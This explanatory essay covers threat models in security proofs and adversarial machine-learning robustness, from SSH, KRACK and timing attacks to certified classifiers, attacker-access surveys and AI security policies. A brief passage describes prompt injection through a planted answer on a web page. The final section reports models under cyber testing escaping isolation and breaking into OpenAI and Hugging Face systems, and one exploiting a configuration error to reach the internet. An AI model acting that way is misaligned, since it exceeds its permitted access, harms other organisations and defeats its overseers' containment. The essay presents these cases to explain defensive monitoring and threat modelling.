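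This would always work against a server that accepted any length, but the attacker would have to send about $2^{27}$ blocks on average, or 2 gigabytes. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software at the time, rejects lengths above $2^{18}$ bytes. A random 32-bit number passes this check about once in $2^{14}$ attempts, when its first 14 bits are zero. OpenSSH also requires the packet to fill a whole number of blocks, which is true of one number in 16. The attack therefore recovers 32 bits with probability $2^{-18}$, or about one in 262,000, and needs at most $2^{14}$ blocks. The server reacts differently depending on which check fails, so an attacker who passes only the first still learns 14 bits.

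Each failed attempt ends the connection, so the attack is most dangerous when a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password every time, which lets the attacker keep trying.

The proof didn't cover this attack because its model treats decryption as a single step. The attacker in the model submits a complete ciphertext and learns whether the server accepts it, but can't send it in pieces and observe how much more data the server waits for. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues note in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* that every model of this type of encryption had left out delivery in pieces until then. The theorem is still true, because an attacker limited to the model's powers can't carry out the attack.

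Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, nevertheless write that the attacks "partially invalidate" the analysis. This is fair if the analysis includes the assumption that the model matches SSH in every respect that matters. The attacks refuted that assumption but left the mathematics intact. SSH is meant to protect messages from people who control the network, and they can send data in pieces. The attacks were therefore within SSH's threat model, although the proof's threat model excluded them.

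Researchers responded by expanding the threat model. Paterson and Watson proved that SSH is secure with another encryption method, counter mode, even if the attacker can deliver ciphertexts in pieces. Others developed a general theory of such attacks. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues later corrected this theory and extended it to prove the security of three newer encryption methods. These proofs cover the 2009 attack, but they apply only to attacks within their own threat models.

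### A gap between two proofs

In 2017, most Wi-Fi networks used the WPA2 security protocol. A device joining a WPA2 network first exchanges four messages with the router, called the "handshake", to agree on a fresh key, then encrypts its data with that key. Researchers had proved both parts secure, but Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack, called key reinstallation or KRACK, that allows someone nearby to decrypt data and sometimes forge it. The blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) examines how the attack was possible despite the handshake's formal proof of security.

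The device starts using the key when it receives the third message, and confirms this in the fourth. If the router doesn't receive the confirmation, it sends the third message again, so an attacker can cause a repeat by blocking the confirmation. Many devices responded to the repeated message by reinstalling the key and resetting their packet counter to its starting value.

The counter matters because the device encrypts each packet by combining it with a string of bits computed from the key and the counter. If the counter repeats, so does the string $k$, and two packets $m_1$ and $m_2$ become

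$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2 .$$

An attacker who can guess one packet, such as a standard request for a web page, can calculate the other. A one-time pad with a reused key has the same weakness.

The handshake proof showed that outsiders don't learn the key, and the attacker never does. The encryption proof assumed that no counter value repeats under the same key, and the device violated this assumption. In the turnstile notation, the encryption's environment $E$ included a condition that the handshake's requirement $R$ did not. Nobody had proved the combination secure, and Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* points out that only portions of the protocol had a formal proof.

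### Timing

Some attacks use information that a system physically gives off, such as its response time, power consumption, heat or noise. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson mention a study of timing in SSH, which sends keystrokes as they are typed during an interactive session. An observer can't read the encrypted keystrokes but can measure the pauses between them. These pauses depend partly on which keys the typist presses, so they reveal something about a password.

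Better encryption would not stop this. Even a one-time pad would leave the pauses unchanged. Its secrecy proof concerns only what the ciphertext $C$ reveals about the message $M$. For an observer who also records the times $T$, it may be that

$$\Pr[M = m \mid C = c,\, T = t] \ne \Pr[M = m] .$$

The proof remains correct however much the times reveal, because $T$ doesn't appear in it. To prevent the leak, the program would have to send packets at times that don't depend on the typing, for example at a constant rate.

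Timing also made the 2009 attack possible again. OpenSSH's developers had changed the server so that counting blocks no longer revealed the length. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found that an attacker could instead measure how long the server spent computing the tag, which takes longer for more data. No proof covered the repaired version, so here the attack exposed an incomplete repair. It recovers only a little text with low probability, and the attacker must be able to send data very quickly. When the researchers scanned the Internet in late 2015, they found about 20,000 OpenSSH servers that were open to the timing attack and another 130,980 running software so old that they were still open to the original one. OpenSSH fixed the timing problem in August 2016.

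### Certified images with the wrong label

Image classifiers can also fail outside a proof's threat model when an attacker makes a different kind of change. One way to obtain a guarantee for an image is randomised smoothing. The classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, labels all of them and reports the most common label. If the copies mostly agree, the image probably lies far from any decision boundary. In the simplest version, if a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would receive the winning label, the answer stays the same for every change of $\ell_2$ length below

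$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, agreement of 84% gives a certified radius of about 0.5, and agreement of 98% gives about 1.0. The classifier can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked such classifiers with changes much larger than the certified radius. Their program searches for a change that makes the noisy copies agree on a wrong label. It penalises rough patterns, large shifts in average colour and differences between the red, green and blue values. The resulting change is mostly a smooth lightening and darkening of the picture, which people hardly notice although its $\ell_2$ length is large. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified that answer.

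When the classifier gave an answer, the less restricted attack always succeeded, and a version that could change only brightness succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table shows the average certified radius for ordinary images and for the attacker's images.

| Images | Noise $\sigma$ | Ordinary images | Attacker's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
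| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's images had the largest radii on average, so someone who trusted images with larger radii more would tend to trust them most. On ImageNet, the attacker's images had larger radii on average only at the lowest noise level, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe them as larger on average throughout. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

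The certificates are still correct. A certificate of radius 0.38 for the altered swan means that every image within 0.38 of it also gets the label "hook". The original photograph gets the label "swan", so it must be more than 0.38 away. The certificate rules out that the altered swan is a slightly changed version of an image that the classifier labels differently, but it doesn't rule out a large change or establish that the label is right.

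Ghiasi and colleagues state that their attack doesn't invalidate the certificates. Other descriptions are less careful. A later version of *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) calls the images "technically outside the adversarial model" but also says that they bypass the defence. They do bypass it if "the defence" means a system that people rely on to recognise swans, but they don't contradict the mathematical claim, which doesn't cover images outside the model.

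### Tests with held-out attacks

These cases don't show how often a system that withstands one kind of attack also withstands another. To find out, researchers train a system against some attacks and test it on others. Kang, Sun and colleagues created a benchmark for this, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They trained 48 networks on photographs from 100 classes, using eight kinds of attack. They then measured how well networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ changes withstood six other attacks. One was an $\ell_1$ attack. The rest warped the image, altered it in the compressed JPEG format, or added fog, snow or a wavy texture, always in the way that did the most damage.

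Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the researchers compare each network with networks trained for the attack in question. For attack $a$ at six sizes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_k \text{accuracy of the tested network at } \epsilon_k}{\sum_k \text{best accuracy of networks trained against } a \text{ at } \epsilon_k} .$$

A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate under attack as the specialists are. The next table shows the results of training against $\ell_\infty$ changes of increasing size, measured in units of 1/255.

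| Limit in training | Accuracy on clean images | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Average score, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small changes made the network more robust to held-out attacks, which were not used in training. But as the training limit rose from 4 to 16, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes kept rising while robustness to the held-out attacks fell. A developer who tested only $\ell_\infty$ changes would have concluded that the network trained at 16 was more robust than the one trained at 4. Training against $\ell_2$ changes raised the average held-out score to 50.7. Training against both kinds together took twice the computation and raised the score only to 50.9.

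In a later version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and chose eight for the main test. They dropped the comparison with specialists and reported plain accuracy. The table gives separate results for two of the eight, the JPEG attack and one that covers the image with coloured polygons.

| Network and training | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Polygons |
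|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, against $\ell_\infty$ | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, against $\ell_2$ | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, against $\ell_\infty$ | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

The ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ changes gained almost 40 percentage points against the JPEG attack and almost nothing against polygons. The large ConvNeXt-V2 never withstood the $\ell_\infty$ attack, yet its average on the eight attacks was nearly as high as that of the ConvNeXt trained to withstand it. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of images without attacks, had the highest average. Kaufmann and colleagues found that $\ell_p$ robustness and robustness to their attacks are correlated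 across networks, but the exceptions are large enough that measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

The benchmark's eight attacks are public, and they count as unforeseen only because its rules forbid developers from training on them. An average score over these attacks therefore measures robustness to a stated set of threats. It is evidence about other attacks to the extent that they resemble these eight.

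### When robustness to one threat reduces robustness to another

Robustness to one attack can also make a classifier less robust to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial task in which a classifier predicts a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue $x_0$ usually equals $y$. Each of the $d$ weak clues is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

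With 10,000 weak clues and $\eta = 0.02$, the sum of the clues when $y = 1$ averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who may shift every clue by 0.04 can lower the average sum from 200 to −200, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%. The strong clue barely changes under this attack. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, which limits the total size of all changes, can lower the sum by at most 2. That hardly affects the accuracy of the classifier that uses the sum, but the attacker can use the whole budget on the strong clue and turn $+1$ into $-1$.

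| Classifier uses | Each clue may shift by 0.04 ($\ell_\infty$) | Total shift of 2 ($\ell_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| the strong clue | withstands | fails |
| the sum of the weak clues | fails | withstands |

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no way of combining the clues solves the problem. For every classifier, the two error rates under attack average at least 50%, which is no better than always answering $+1$. They also found a conflict nearly as strong between $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts of an image.

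The task is much simpler than classifying real images, and Tramèr and Boneh don't take it as proof that such conflicts are unavoidable in practice. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed a milder conflict. Networks trained to withstand several kinds of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for a single kind. Attackers who could combine a little noise with a small rotation were more successful than those who had to choose one, so a network can withstand each kind of change separately and still fail against a mixture.

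### A bound on the loss outside the threat model

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, looked for conditions under which robustness to the threat model used in training must extend to a different one. They call the threat model used in training the source, $S$, and the one the attacker follows the target, $T$. If $T$ is contained in $S$, the attacker is foreseen, and low loss under $S$ guarantees low loss under $T$. They call the attacker unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more. This definition is stricter than that of Kang and colleagues, who call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence didn't know about it.

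Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the worst-case losses of a classifier under the two threat models. The classifier consists of a part $h$ that turns an image into a list of features and a part that turns the features into an answer. The bound depends on how far an attacker can move the features:

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T), \qquad V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

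Here $T(x)$ is the perturbation set around the image $x$, and the constants $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how much the loss and the second part of the classifier can change when their inputs change. If no perturbation in $T(x)$ changes the features much, the loss can't rise much either.

A developer who doesn't know $T$ can't calculate $V(h,T)$ but can calculate $V(h,S)$, so Dai and colleagues ask when low variation under $S$ ensures low variation under $T$. It does for features that are linear functions of the image, under a mild condition, if both threat models consist of norm balls. For example, doubling the radius of a single ball exactly doubles the variation of such features. Arbitrary functions may have low variation under $S$ and high variation under $T$. If $S$ contains only the unaltered image, every network has zero variation under $S$, however much it varies on altered images. A network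 could also be constant up to a distance of 8/255 and change abruptly just beyond it. The bound therefore extends a guarantee beyond $S$ only with an additional assumption that links $S$ to $T$.

Dai and colleagues used the idea to improve training by penalising networks whose features vary a lot under $S$. The table shows the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. From the third row on, the attacker may use either those changes or the additional kind.

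| The attacker may use | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (clean images) | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 8/255 | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| also $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| also $\ell_2$ changes up to 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| also small warps of the image | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| also changes of colour | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| all of these | 2.5% | 12.6% |

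With standard training, robustness carried over completely to the colour changes but hardly at all to the warps. The penalty improved robustness most against the warps, slightly reduced it against the $\ell_2$ changes, and lowered accuracy on clean images by ten percentage points. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be quite loose and may poorly predict the loss under a new attack. They measured variation in 315 versions of a neural network and found that variation under $T$ grew roughly in step with variation under $S$, but they don't know whether this must hold for neural networks in general.

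### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Some defences reported to work against new attacks were tested with a new way of searching for damaging changes, but not necessarily with a new kind of change. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes a defence that adds a few trained inputs to an image network. Its developers trained it with one standard attack algorithm and tested it with AutoAttack, a stronger set of algorithms. The defence raised the largest network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.8% to 60.1%. This is good evidence that it works against more than the algorithm used in training, but it doesn't show that the network would withstand warps or fog.

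*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector to recognise images produced by one simple gradient attack and found that it worked less well on a dissimilar attack. Its accuracy on images from other gradient attacks averaged 99.8%. On TIPIM, the least similar of the eight attacks tested, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 84%, compared with an average of 99% on the others.

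*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers many more systems. Its researchers adapted 40 pretrained networks to six image collections in several ways, training them against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255. They tested the resulting 1,440 classifiers on these changes, on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes, and on common distortions. How well robustness carried over depended on the type of network, its original training and how it was adapted. Convolutional networks, an older design, often did better than newer attention-based ones. A carry-over rate measured on one design may therefore not hold for another, even if the attacks are the same. The researchers also caution that all their distortions were artificial. Earlier work found that robustness to artificial distortions only weakly predicts robustness to natural changes, although the link is stronger when the tests include many kinds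 of distortion.

Averages also hide the worst cases. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, cites a benchmark of 16 networks, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that language-model defences against prompt injection often do well on some tasks and fail on others. Defence is hardest when the attacker's aim resembles the user's. For example, if a user asks a question about a web page where an attacker has planted a false answer, the page need not contain any instruction for a defence to detect.

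These results support statements such as "networks of this design, trained against $\ell_2$ changes, also resist the JPEG attack". They don't support a general rule for estimating accuracy outside the threat model, such as expecting half of the certified accuracy to remain. A certificate gives a minimum accuracy within its threat model, while a test with an attack outside it gives only a maximum.

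Some researchers therefore plan for defences to change after deployment. *Auto-ART* describes work on "continual adaptive robustness", in which developers retrain a system as new attack types appear, while trying to keep it robust to old ones. Each round adds the new attack to the threat model, but only after somebody has discovered it, which took seven years in the case of the SSH proof.

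## Judging whether a threat model is the right one

In October 2002, a US government programme certified Windows 2000 under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products. Evaluators checked it against requirements that the National Security Agency had written for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community", in which people might try to breach security casually or by accident. The requirements also assumed that the same managers controlled every other computer the system communicated with. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread over the Internet to computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. This didn't contradict the certificate, because the worm came from machines outside the buyers' control, but it meant the certificate was of little use to anyone who wanted to connect a computer to the Internet.

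A robustness claim can be true within its threat model and still not help the people who rely on it. A threat model is adequate for a particular use if a system that is robust under it will probably also keep the claimed property in that use. Judging this requires facts about the attackers and the system's environment, which neither a proof nor a test supplies.

### Tests of adequacy

A threat model should cover what likely attackers can do. Suppose that a share $q$ of the attacks a system actually meets fall inside its threat model, and that at most a share $r$ of those succeed. If every attack outside the threat model succeeds, the overall success rate is as high as

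$$q\,r + (1 - q) .$$

With $r$ = 5% and $q$ = 30%, up to 71.5% of attacks succeed. To keep the overall success rate below 10% in this worst case, the developer needs a threat model that covers about 95% of attacks. The share $q$ also tends to fall over time, because attackers who notice that one method fails will try others.

The developer should choose the threat model before testing the defence. Suppose a useless defence has a 10% chance of passing a test under any one threat model, through luck or a weak attack. If the results are independent, a developer who tries 20 threat models has an 88% chance of finding at least one under which the defence passes. A reader who sees only that result will assume that the developer chose the threat model because it mattered. Narrowing a claim after a failed test is legitimate if the developer reports the failure.

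The threat model should cover the whole deployed system. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, lists five parties in a typical AI system: the company that provides the model, the sources of its training data, the customers, the data that users feed in, and the outside systems that the model consults. If any one of them misbehaves, the whole system can too. If a threat model for an email assistant considers only what customers type, it leaves out a stranger whose email makes the assistant forward the user's messages, and a provider who misuses those messages. These parties have reason to distrust each other, so a threat model that suits the provider by treating the customer as the attacker may not suit the customer.

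A threat model should state what it excludes, especially when nobody can describe the system completely. Any model of a complex system may omit something important, which can give its users false confidence. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that oversimplified models do harm when people don't understand their limits, so they want the limits to be part of the model. Someone who thinks of a new threat should be able to tell from a short section of the specification whether the claim covers it. A general rule such as "the attacker may send any message but cannot open the device" makes this possible, whereas a new threat may be missing from lists of covered and excluded attacks.

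Hall and colleagues describe several benefits of stating assumptions. Users can prepare for failures and decide where not to use a product. Researchers can test an assumption or look for ways to do without it. When an assumption turns out to be false, people can quickly find the designs that depend on it. For example, the researchers who broke SIDH, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, noted at once that their attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that quantum computers can't break.

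Even an incomplete threat model can provide these benefits, but only if people read its assumptions. The requirements behind the Windows 2000 certificate were public and assumed friendly users, but a buyer who saw only the word "certified" would not have known that.

Finally, developers should be able to revise a threat model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists plans for periodic updates among the elements that developers' policies share. When developers revise a threat model, they should keep the old version and its date on record so that readers can still see which earlier claims failed.

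### Too narrow or too generous

Critics of research on adversarial attacks make two opposite complaints. The first is that researchers choose threat models that are too narrow, or that suit their defences. For example, dozens of papers assumed that attackers make only tiny changes to images, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attacker who had to keep to such changes. In another case, Deep and colleagues' reply filter blocked almost exactly what their scoring program counted as a leak.

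The other complaint is that researchers assume attackers have more access than real ones do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked people who build AI systems what outsiders can reach. They recruited participants between April and July 2023, mostly through social media and online groups for practitioners. Of the 271 people who took part in the anonymous survey, 201 answered all 43 questions. Each participant described one project, including who could see or change its training data, send it inputs, read its outputs or obtain the model.

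The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack: evasion, poisoning, backdoors (hidden patterns that trigger an output of the attacker's choice), copying a model by querying it, determining whether a particular record was in the training data, and inferring sensitive properties of that data. Each was possible against some of the systems. But in 25.1% of the projects, outsiders had no access to anything, and in another 32.8% they could only send inputs and see outputs. White-box evasion, which requires access to the model and a way to submit inputs, was possible in 4.1% of projects, while black-box evasion was possible in 34.6%.

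The table compares the number of queries that published attacks need with the number that the participants' systems allow. About 19% of participants didn't answer this question.

| Queries | Evasion attacks that need this many | Model-copying attacks that need this many | Systems that allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
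| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

Most companies allow either few queries or an unlimited number, whereas most attacks need a number in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers should study attacks that use fewer than 100 queries. The mismatch is only partial, however, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries is still possible wherever queries are unlimited. By these figures, such an attack is possible against about 24% of the systems, and one that needed only a handful of queries would be possible against about 44%.

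The assumptions about training data were also generous to the attacker. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could access their training data directly. Attackers can also tamper with data at a public source before the company collects it, but fewer than 10.7% of participants took between 10% and 30% of their data from such sources. Grosse and colleagues recommend studying attackers who can alter less than 10%.

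They also found that research was too narrow in places. Academic papers mostly study a model on its own, while companies build models into larger systems. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) started from somebody else's model and trained it further, a setting that only 12 of 32 papers on backdoors had examined.

The survey covers only access that companies knowingly give, so it leaves out theft, bribery and leaks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real threats may be greater. Most participants worked in Europe or North America. The margin of error is about six percentage points. The researchers turned away people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, so the figures describe companies' own models in 2023, not the public chatbots and agents of 2026, to which almost anyone can send messages.

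### Meeting a threat outside the model

Even if an attack is possible, changing the model may be an expensive way to stop it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the cost of errors with and without a robust model. An ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and a robust one has the lower accuracy $A - z$. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. The two models cost the same when

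$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z) .$$

If both kinds of error are equally bad, this simplifies to $z = pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy, if 1% of its inputs are attacks, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The equation leaves out the extra computation needed to train a robust model, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much.

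The result depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does. If it does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to 8.7 points. The robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel compared with ordinary ones of similar design lost 7.6 points on average, which would then be acceptable. But those robust classifiers labelled only about 53% of attacked images correctly. If the robust model stops only 53% of attacks, the acceptable loss falls to 5.4 points, and the ordinary model again does less harm overall.

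Raff and colleagues then judge how realistic each kind of attack is for an average company, depending on what the attacker knows.

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | unrealistic | unrealistic | impractical |
| Extracting data or copying the model | solvable by other means | solvable by other means | impractical |
| Evasion | realistic | realistic | impractical |

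They consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For instance, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. For most other attacks, they recommend changes to the system around the model. A company can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which exposes later tampering. It can also add random noise to protect individual records, require customers to register before they query the model, and have people check a random sample of its answers.

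One of Raff and colleagues' eight cases involves a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters stole photographs, animated them with deepfake software and obtained $77 million. Instead of making the face recogniser more robust, Raff and colleagues would have people register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing invoices. This moves the defence to another part of the system and works against any method of fooling the camera.

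Some of their ratings are too reassuring. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a signature doesn't help if the attacker poisons the data before the company collects it. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 17% of the participants whose training data was closed to outsiders still took more than half of it from public sources. Raff and colleagues also cite experiments in which gray-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. But an attacker who makes five independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

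Raff and colleagues describe an exception to the rule about white-box attacks. Cylance sold an antivirus program with a learned detector. People who took the program apart found text that the detector associated with harmless files and added that text to malicious ones. Shipping a model to customers gives attackers this kind of access, and Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable defences in such cases. They also recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers, companies whose models become part of other products, and targets as valuable as banks. For other companies, they expect the balance to shift towards robust models as ordinary security improves and attacks on models become the easiest way in.

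### What strong attackers are useful for

The Cylance case also supports the main defense of studying unrealistic attackers, which is that doing so reveals weaknesses before real attackers find them. In 2005, researchers had already described the same trick against spam filters, adding "good words" to junk mail. Raff and colleagues note that the antivirus attack was a rediscovery of this trick and that better knowledge of the literature might have helped.

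Another reason to study strong attackers is that access can change quickly. A company can raise or remove a 50-query limit by changing a setting, and if someone steals the model, a black-box attacker can become a white-box one overnight. Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on settings that are so easy to change. If a system withstands a white-box attacker with no query limit, its developer doesn't need to predict which weaker attackers will appear.

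The argument applies better to some strong or unusual attackers than to others. If all known defences fail against an attacker, the test can't help a company choose between them. Raff and colleagues discuss an attack on voice recognition that depends on a room of known size and a loudspeaker at a fixed distance. Such an attack doesn't reveal much about fraud over the telephone. Raff and colleagues value research on these attacks because it helps to explain what models learn, but they don't expect it to make deployed products safer. A developer can use the strongest available attacker to look for weaknesses and still base spending on the attackers it is likely to face.

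### Attackers in standards and policies

Institutions that write security requirements have to decide which attackers a product or company should withstand. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators grade attackers by the effort an attack takes, based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment required. The grades in the 2022 edition run from basic to high. A certificate for a smart card that withstands attackers graded high is therefore a much stronger claim than one for a product tested against attackers graded basic.

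In 2024, the research institute RAND published a similar scale for protecting AI model weights from theft, with five security levels that correspond to attackers with increasing resources. The attacker at level 3 is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. At level 5, it is comparable to a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a leading state. A claim of level 3 security is more informative than a claim of "strong security" because it identifies roughly which attackers the company expects to keep out.

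Such a claim can be true and still inadequate. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs and other groups without state backing, but it can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. If governments are likely to want the weights, level 3 security doesn't cover all the likely attackers.

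The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define a "security goal" that specifies the attackers their security measures are meant to stop. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and it must take account of its models' current and possible future capabilities. The code therefore requires a threat model but leaves its strength to the developer. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the code and with a California law.

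Some developers also name the attackers they don't expect to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set a security standard that covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, along with a few other groups with comparable resources. Governments and customers could then see the remaining danger and ask whether it was acceptable.

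Exclusions in a policy like this can go out of date quickly. According to Anthropic, three new versions of the policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, the last of them version 3.4. Anyone citing what the policy covers or excludes therefore has to say which version they mean.

### Revising a threat model after an incident

Developers can also overlook an attacker because they think of it as part of the system they are protecting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident of this kind from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that the tests could reveal their full abilities. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that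 hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed the incident as one of two developments that highlighted the growing risks of more capable AI. The company announced further measures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), an account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that the incident showed isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and monitors everything its frontier research models do. It also tests the barriers by having teams of models try to escape. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output of frontier research models also stops if that system becomes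 unavailable.

These measures imply a wider threat model, in which the company's own model is a possible source of attack. In the notation used for the turnstile, the environment $E$ no longer includes the assumption that the model stays where its developers put it. The EU code had moved in this direction a year before the incident, by counting models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage among the insider threats developers should address.

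In September, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it dealt with the problem. If it had relied on isolation alone, the error might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach, so its monitoring and its ability to halt a model have to work even when isolation fails.
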